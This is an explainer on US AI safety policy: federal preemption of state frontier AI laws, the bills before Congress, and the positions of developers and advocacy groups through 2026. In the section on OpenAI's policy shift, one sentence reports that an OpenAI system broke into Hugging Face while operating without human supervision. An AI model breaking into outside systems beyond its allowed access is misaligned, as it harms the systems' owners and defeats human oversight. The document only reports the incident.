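# Who should set AI safety rules in the United States, and what form a federal standard should take

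## What does a "federal AI standard" mean, and who is arguing about it?

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety requirements for the most powerful AI systems, but three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed their own. Since 2025, Congress, the White House, the companies that build these systems and groups that campaign for tighter control over them have argued about what should replace or supplement those state laws. Many of them say they want a "national" or "federal" standard, but the phrase has at least three meanings, which obscures much of the disagreement.

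In Washington, a "federal AI standard" most often means one national law instead of many state laws. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill on advanced AI in July 2026. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), promised a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The White House had used the phrase the same way in March, when it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) reports. A uniform law could have strict or weak safety requirements, and "minimally burdensome" suggests weak ones.

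Engineers use "standard" to mean a written specification or method, such as a procedure for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Companies usually adopt these standards voluntarily. Both senses of the word can appear in one paragraph. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a June 2026 draft bill that would establish "a national standard" by law and have a federal center develop voluntary standards for AI security.

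The third meaning is a required level of safety. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On that view, a uniform law is not worth having if it protects people less than the state laws it replaces.

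Two people can support a federal standard and want opposite things. A developer may want one light set of rules to replace those of the fifty states, while a campaigner may want a strict national minimum that states can exceed. Trahan has moved from the first position toward the second. In July she praised her bill for giving developers a single national standard, but by November she had outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place.

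### The legal terms

A *statute* is a binding law that a legislature passes. A *regulation* is a binding rule that an agency writes, which it can do only if a statute gives it the power. A *technical standard* is a specification or method that is voluntary unless a law, regulation or contract requires it.

*Preemption* is when federal law overrides state law, which the Constitution ranks lower. In *express* preemption, Congress writes into the statute which state laws it displaces, as section 9 of the July bill does. In *conflict* preemption, a court sets aside a state law because nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or because it obstructs what Congress set out to do. This can happen even if the federal law never mentions the states.

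A *floor* is a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force, and a *ceiling* is a federal rule that states may not exceed. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while the June draft proposed a federal deadline of 15 days. If Congress adopted the 15-day deadline as a floor, developers would still have to report to New York within 72 hours, but if it were a ceiling, New York would have to accept the 15 days.

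A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model above some threshold of size or capability. Most US bills set that threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill, counts both the original training run and later rounds of training toward that total.

### Who can do what

Congress has the most options. It can write safety duties into a statute, leave the details to an agency, and either displace or protect state law. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said this a day after President Trump signed an order on state AI laws in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

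Under their existing powers, federal agencies can mostly only invite AI developers to cooperate on safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidance and tests models by agreement with their developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

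The executive branch does not rely only on voluntary measures, though. Ten days after that order, the government used export controls, which are meant for goods and technology leaving the country, to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. More recently, a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

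States can legislate on AI safety until federal law displaces theirs, and their attorneys general can sue companies. Private standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, can write detailed methods but cannot require anyone to use them or fine those who don't. The July bill gave these bodies a small potential role by requiring developers to explain how their safety plans incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices, but it didn't name any.

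### What the three state laws require

Much of the fight over preemption is about three statutes on *catastrophic risk*: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. Their definitions of the term vary a little, but they cover mass casualties, with thresholds between 50 and 100 people in the bills CSIS compared, or more than $1 billion in damage. The causes they list include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control.

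The core duties are nearly the same everywhere. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a *frontier AI framework*, its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Deadlines, audits and penalties differ, and CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* both compare them.

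| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside audit | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used one | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
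| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

Accounts differ on when the Illinois law takes effect. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, only the annual disclosure statements and a ban on false statements start on 1 January 2027, and the other duties start a year later. According to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, the whole law takes effect in January 2027 except for the audits, which start in 2028.

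These laws cover process and disclosure. Each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it would treat a model as dangerous. None of the three laws contains the shutdown requirement that helped make SB 1047, an earlier California bill, controversial. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. So the states have not yet set much of a standard in the third sense of the word.

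California may start setting baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to the companies, as Newsom recommended on 18 November 2026. His recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom had recently signed two further laws, one setting up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models and the other a registry of AI auditors. Any bill that freezes state law would do so while California's rules are still changing.

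State laws can also produce a national standard without Congress. The three states have about 20% of the US population, but lawmakers estimate that they make up about 40% of the country's AI market (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). People in other states can also read the safety frameworks that companies publish to comply with California law.

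### How the argument reached December 2026

- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill, as TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025) records. The moratorium began as a ten-year pause, and a five-year compromise had also failed to save it.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens some federal funding.
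- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes its legislative framework, which asks Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to keep states out of regulating AI development.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that pairs safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.
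- 23 July 2026: The same two members introduce the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which carries over the draft's frontier safety rules and adds emergency powers to restrict a dangerous model.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new majorities take over in January 2027.
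- 19 November 2026: Trahan outlines a revised FRONTIER Act, which would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. On the same day Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outline the SAFE AI Act, which would set binding federal safety requirements.
- 3 December 2026: Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduces the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

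Almost every successive proposal would displace less state law than the one before. The 2025 moratorium covered most state regulation of AI, while the June draft covered only laws on model development. The July bill was narrower still, with preemption limited to catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill still targeted all three state frontier laws, which the summary names. The November outline would leave in place any of those laws that protects more than the federal rule does.

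Hashim and colleagues, who write for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compare the last three proposals and find that they share the same basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run an evaluation system for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three proposals would preempt stronger state laws.

The bills differ on what a developer would have to prove. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act amounts to a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government-set safety standards and would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three but warn that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. They plainly favor strong legislation, so they mean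 "strongest" as praise, but a startup founder could read the same comparison as a list of burdens.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act's federal safety requirements would be "a floor – not a ceiling". The Act would set a federal standard in the third sense but nearly the opposite of one in the first, since developers would still be subject to state rules.

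None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft whose only Republican sponsor is Maloy of Utah. A week after outlining the revised FRONTIER Act, Trahan had not published its text, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The original had been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July, and Obernolte was hoping for a hearing there in November, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

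### Who is on which side

The technology industry is itself divided, so the debate isn't simply between industry and safety advocates. When Illinois passed its law, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported it and sent representatives to the signing. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the mandatory audits.

Anthropic is hard to place in this debate. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Six weeks after Politico published it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams).

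Advocates are also split, mostly over how much preemption they would accept in exchange for federal duties. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing as written. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credits the July bill with progress but faults it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, came to support the July bill after its sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Others think the whole negotiation doesn't go far enough, and Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI.

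Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is open to preemption. In December 2025 he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". He now says he would reject a bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling, and he is drafting a bill that would set minimum requirements for testing, auditing and disclosure.

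## What does the AI industry want, and why?

Technology trade associations mostly want Congress to write one set of AI rules and stop the states from adding their own. OpenAI and Anthropic also ask Congress for binding safety duties, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model. Anthropic's chief executive now says states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

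### The case for one rulebook

Companies rarely build and sell an AI model within one state. *After Reconciliation*, an essay in favor of preemption, gives the example of a model that developers train in Ohio, deploy in Arizona and refine in Massachusetts. All three states could try to regulate it. Since a developer can't easily ship fifty versions of a model, the strictest state could end up setting the rules for people in other states, who can't vote for its legislators.

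Duplicated work also costs money. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, describes how differing state laws could slow the spread of AI. Companies delay launches while they build features and rewrite contracts for particular states. Each state becomes a separate, smaller market that developers have less reason to serve. If one large state lets private citizens or a hostile attorney general sue over an AI tool, insurers may refuse to cover it. Even where state laws have similar requirements, a company's lawyers have to check the same event against three slightly different definitions of catastrophic risk.

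Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce says the burden falls hardest on small businesses. A company with ten employees may need much the same legal advice as one with ten thousand. This is a good argument against AI laws that cover every business, but a weaker one against the three frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to large developers.

Another argument for a federal standard is national security. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and experts on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. No private company can replicate these, and a state agency trying to find out whether a model can help design a pathogen would mostly lack them too. But this only shows that the federal government should test models, which it can do without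 Congress cancelling California's incident-reporting rules.

Supporters of preemption also cite competition with China. Wagener writes that preemption would help the United States win the AI race, and Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) describes regulatory fragmentation as a threat to national security. Its signatories asked only for temporary preemption while Congress worked out a lasting framework. If rules slow American developers, a strict federal law could do so as much as a strict state law, so the China argument supports light rules more than federal ones.

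### Does the patchwork cost $600 billion?

Wagener estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. About $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue and the other $39 billion from cheaper government contracts.

Wagener calculated the tax figure from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which expects AI to raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That is about $660 billion in 2035 alone. Federal receipts average 17.3% of GDP, so the Treasury would collect about $114 billion more that year. Adding the smaller revenue gains from the previous nine years gives a total of $561 billion.

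Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, but Wagener attributes that whole effect to preemption. He treats the Congressional Budget Office's baseline as GDP without preemption, then adds all of Penn Wharton's gain to get GDP with preemption. The difference between the two is the effect of preemption only if AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years unless Congress overrode the states.

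Wagener writes that without preemption, adoption would slow and most of the benefits would arrive after 2035. He also reports that American workers who use AI tools are already 15% more productive on average, a gain made with state laws in force. He describes ways state laws could hold AI back but doesn't measure how much they do. If they held back a tenth of the forecast gain, preempting them would add about $56 billion in revenue.

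He calls his estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast is the lowest of the four he considered. But using the lowest forecast does little to make the estimate conservative when he attributes 100% of that forecast to preemption.

The $39 billion also depends on a guess. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He assumes, without giving a source, that uniform rules would increase AI adoption among contractors by 20%. He multiplies this by the 15% productivity gain to get a 3% saving, and assumes that contractors would pass all of it on in lower prices.

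In another calculation, CCIA used different growth figures and got about $204 billion in extra revenue over ten years, just over a third of Wagener's $561 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion is based on the association's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

Wagener also counts state bills, using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Lawmakers had introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about one in nine. New York lawmakers introduced 131 and enacted five. The Chamber of Commerce tends to quote the number introduced. Jordan Crenshaw, who writes for it, cites "over 1,100" bills as evidence of a growing patchwork without saying how many became law.

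Those data end on 10 July 2025, so the 131 laws include none of the three frontier laws that Congress is now debating.

There is little independent evidence on compliance costs. Crenshaw cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that the state's SB-205 would leave it with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. But that law is about algorithmic discrimination, and the institute made its projection before the law was due to take effect. The projection is therefore little help in estimating what a frontier developer spends on publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident.

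OpenAI supports all three states' frontier AI laws and says they share common requirements. CSIS also found that the same few measures recur across state bills and international rules. A developer that reported every serious incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if someone might die, would meet all three states' deadlines. The laws differ mainly in how strict they are, and the cost of following the strictest is probably small for developers as large as OpenAI.

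The industry has a better case about future laws. Wagener expects each state to pass two or three AI laws every year, and California is already considering much stricter rules on frontier models. Companies may reasonably worry about complying with twenty dissimilar laws, even if they can comply with three similar ones.

### Trade associations and developers

CCIA has been fighting state bills one at a time. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. In Washington, the trade associations BSA and ITI supported the June draft, which paired federal safety duties with preemption. NetChoice, another trade association, objects to mandatory audits, as TechNet did in Illinois.

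Trahan's November outline makes that bargain less attractive to companies. They would take on new federal duties while stricter state laws stayed in force, so they would lose much of the uniformity they wanted in return. In July, CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the original bill.

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, two days before the draft came out. It calls its approach "reverse federalism": states try out safety laws first, and Congress then adopts what they have in common. The company would have Congress require developers to do the following:

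- evaluate severe risks and explain why any that remain are acceptable
- publish safety frameworks and transparency reports
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report critical safety incidents
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft
- protect whistleblowers

Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would also evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still legislate on issues like child safety and electricity, and companies would remain liable for severe harm.

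This goes further than NetChoice or TechNet would on audits, but it leaves the final decision with the developer. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the same position in Washington that week, urging lawmakers to fund government testing and reject pre-release approvals. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the company described preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk.

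By September OpenAI had become friendlier to state laws. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, and said that states should keep legislating until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also endorsed four California bills, including the two on independent assessors and AI auditors that Newsom later signed. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of these bills, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. The change also followed news that an OpenAI system had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while operating without human supervision.

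NDTV reports that critics close to the White House suspect large developers also want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Lehane answers that the rules should cover only the handful of laboratories building the most capable models and leave startups alone. That would spare most small companies, but a startup trying to catch up with OpenAI would still bear the full cost as it reached the frontier.

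A less cynical reason for a developer to want binding rules is that a company that slows down for safety falls behind rivals that don't. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and it says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this argument on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes the two principles behind the shared industry standards they proposed. Developers would accept limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and could raise those limits as safety techniques improve. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing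 each new capability threshold.

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare these scores. OpenAI has asked Congress for a mandatory law, but the limits are its most ambitious proposal, and InfoCom notes that Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce them and what role governments would have.

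Google's and Microsoft's positions are harder to determine. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as leading developers that have published blueprints for federal legislation. Common Dreams judges the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI less detailed than Anthropic's, with fewer explicit limits on developers.

Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have sought influence through campaign money. By June 2026 Meta's political committees had spent $1.9 million, including on state races in Texas and Illinois, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Two other Meta committees held another $65 million unspent. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had each given $12.5 million to the super PAC Leading the Future by the end of January, according to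 Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) The tracker later put the two founders' total at $50 million.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's position on state laws has moved during 2026. In June, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company said preemption should be "surgical". States would keep their powers over matters such as child safety and consumer protection but would give way on the safety functions that a federal law covered. In October came the leaked draft bill that safety advocates thought weak. Then, on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. They would apply to companies at or near the frontier, according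 to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), which sets out what each would involve:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents that their models cause.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or outside bodies that it authorizes, would test models and audit developers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release under a defined procedure.
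3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's, so that they could check how its safety measures operate in practice.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The regulator could extend the wait.
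5. **Pacing the frontier.** Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capabilities. The authorities could stop a developer from training or deploying a model that fell short of the standard for its level.

Amodei's proposal differs most from OpenAI's blueprint in that it would let the government stop a model, even during training. OpenAI would have CAISI evaluate the model but leave the decision to the developer. Several of Amodei's ideas also resemble those in the SAFE AI Act.

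Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that followed every regulation could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Wagener treats liability under state law as one of the main burdens of having different AI rules in different states.

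He shares the industry's worry about China, and rejects a pause in AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down, such as its export controls, which he wants to keep.

Anthropic is already trying out a weaker version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei expects the delay could grow. Anthropic is asking for a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, longer than it has yet accepted alone, which fits the competitive argument for regulation.

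The proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Critics quoted by Common Dreams thought the proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Rep. Casar repeated his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but doubts that the risk assessments would have much force. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. As a warning, he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate one as its real policy. He also worries about embedded evaluators, because the companies that have let them in still withhold some information to protect their intellectual property. Amodei's principles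 are only an outline, so Congress would have to settle these details.

### What the campaign groups spent and asked for

Two networks of political committees did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms, and AI executives helped fund both. The totals and results in this table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
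|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei and other AI safety supporters |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| What it wanted | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter regulation of AI |

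Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that the company barred the group from spending the donation on elections. Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own.

Leading the Future asked candidates to support a "national regulatory framework" for AI. NOTUS calls that phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. Zac Moffatt, a strategist for the group, told Fox News that it backs "pro-innovation candidates" who understand the need for such a framework. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (2026) describes the main dispute between the committees as whether one national system should take precedence over state laws.

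The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for Congress there in the June Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and he lost. The victory cost Leading the Future further donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, later said he would not give again.

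Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't mean much, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Some of the winners also may not support the group's agenda. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

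Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws. It also backed Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor. But blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so even a bill they all support will need at least four Republican votes.

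## What do AI safety advocates want, and why?

Most AI safety advocates want Congress to pass binding rules for frontier developers. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in Common Dreams, says that the only protections now in place are "completely voluntary" and that no agency can investigate a serious AI incident. This is roughly true of federal law, but it overlooks the three state laws. Many advocates have opposed giving up states' power to write their own rules, which federal proposals have usually required. When the Great American AI Act came out in June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that many safety groups opposed it.

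### The case for an equal exchange

The advocates' main argument starts from how seldom Congress legislates on AI. The law firm Steptoe (2025) tracks federal AI bills, and in December 2025 it listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without the subject's consent. The midterms haven't raised expectations much. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, neither Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, nor Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), expected a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

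AI, meanwhile, changes within months. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the panel. The June draft, for example, included no emergency powers to restrict a dangerous model, and its sponsors added such powers seven weeks later. Sponsors publish discussion drafts to revise them, but if Congress had passed that one, it would have stopped the states from regulating model development until 2029.

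A weak federal law that blocks the states could stay in force long after it stopped fitting the technology. Bullock expects the risks to become harder to deny as models improve, so states will pass laws in the next few years that were not politically realistic in 2026. Preemption would stop those laws, and Congress might not return to the subject for a long time, which would mean "locking in a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework".

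Advocates conclude that states should give up power only in exchange for federal protection worth at least as much, the test Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed in June. This test is hard to apply because a federal law could cover the same subjects as the state laws it displaces but impose weaker duties, or impose equal duties that start two years later. Even a federal law that exactly matched today's state laws could prevent states from tightening them.

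The argument depends on states using the power they keep, and their record is mixed. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill Fiefia wrote in Utah that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

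But advocates don't need every state to act. As supporters of preemption complain, the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country.

### What Bullock would trade

Bullock called the June draft "net-negative as written", but he doesn't think the state laws are good enough either. Under the Illinois law, for example, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the law doesn't explicitly let the state write detailed rules for audits. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed the auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and written rules on conflicts of interest.

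California's disclosure law has a similar weakness. Elon Musk often warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, yet his company xAI complies with the law by publishing a framework that Bullock describes as barebones, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents.

He also argues that a federal agency should start building expertise in AI early, because it can't do so in a few days or months. If AI turns out to need serious regulation, the federal government will almost certainly have to do it, because it has far more staff and expertise than any state. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment used much the same reasoning to argue for accepting the June draft's terms, according to Transformer. Advocates could hope that a Democratic Congress would pass something better,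 but they would lose time waiting.

Democrats won Congress, and the leading bills now leave stronger state laws in place, so the advocates who gambled on holding out in June have been offered better terms. But none of those bills is law, and the federal government has gone another six months without the powers that Bullock and Leicht wanted it to start using.

Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good because it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and he thought courts would apply that phrase to much more than the three frontier laws. He expected it to displace parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps some state rules on children's chatbots. States would have lost protections on subjects where the federal bill offered none. In a letter that Fiefia signed, 203 state lawmakers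 from 42 states also warned that technology companies would use the clause to get state laws struck down in court.

Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would displace state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks and replace them with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it. He also wanted changes to the draft's federal rules. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, and he wanted it to cover employees who disclose serious dangers even when no law has been broken. He also wanted it to make clear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor, handed over its records and then ignored the auditor's advice.

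This position is in some tension with Bullock's earlier view that the loss of future state laws was by far the more important problem with the draft, because one-to-one preemption would still stop states from tightening their frontier laws. He seems to think a federal agency able to update its own rules would be worth that loss, as long as states kept their powers over everything else.

In July the sponsors narrowed the preemption to roughly the subjects he had named. *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, quotes him calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He still saw flaws in it, but his praise shows that his objection in June was to the terms.

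### Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed preemption more firmly. Days before the June draft came out, it launched ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, said the draft would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. He argued that state legislators had spent two decades protecting people from technology companies while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be a "generational mistake".

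Steinhauser's position left more room for a deal because it implied that a stronger bill might justify some preemption. He praised the draft for being bipartisan and for taking catastrophic risk and loss of control seriously, but said it did not justify preempting the states, which had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

ARI treated the July bill as something to fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the changes that the sponsors had made and gave them credit for letting the government halt a deployment. Besides the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations, it had four main complaints:

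- Preemption would take effect immediately, but the private auditors who were supposed to oversee developers would take years to set up. Illinois would lose its audit requirement before the federal one was working.
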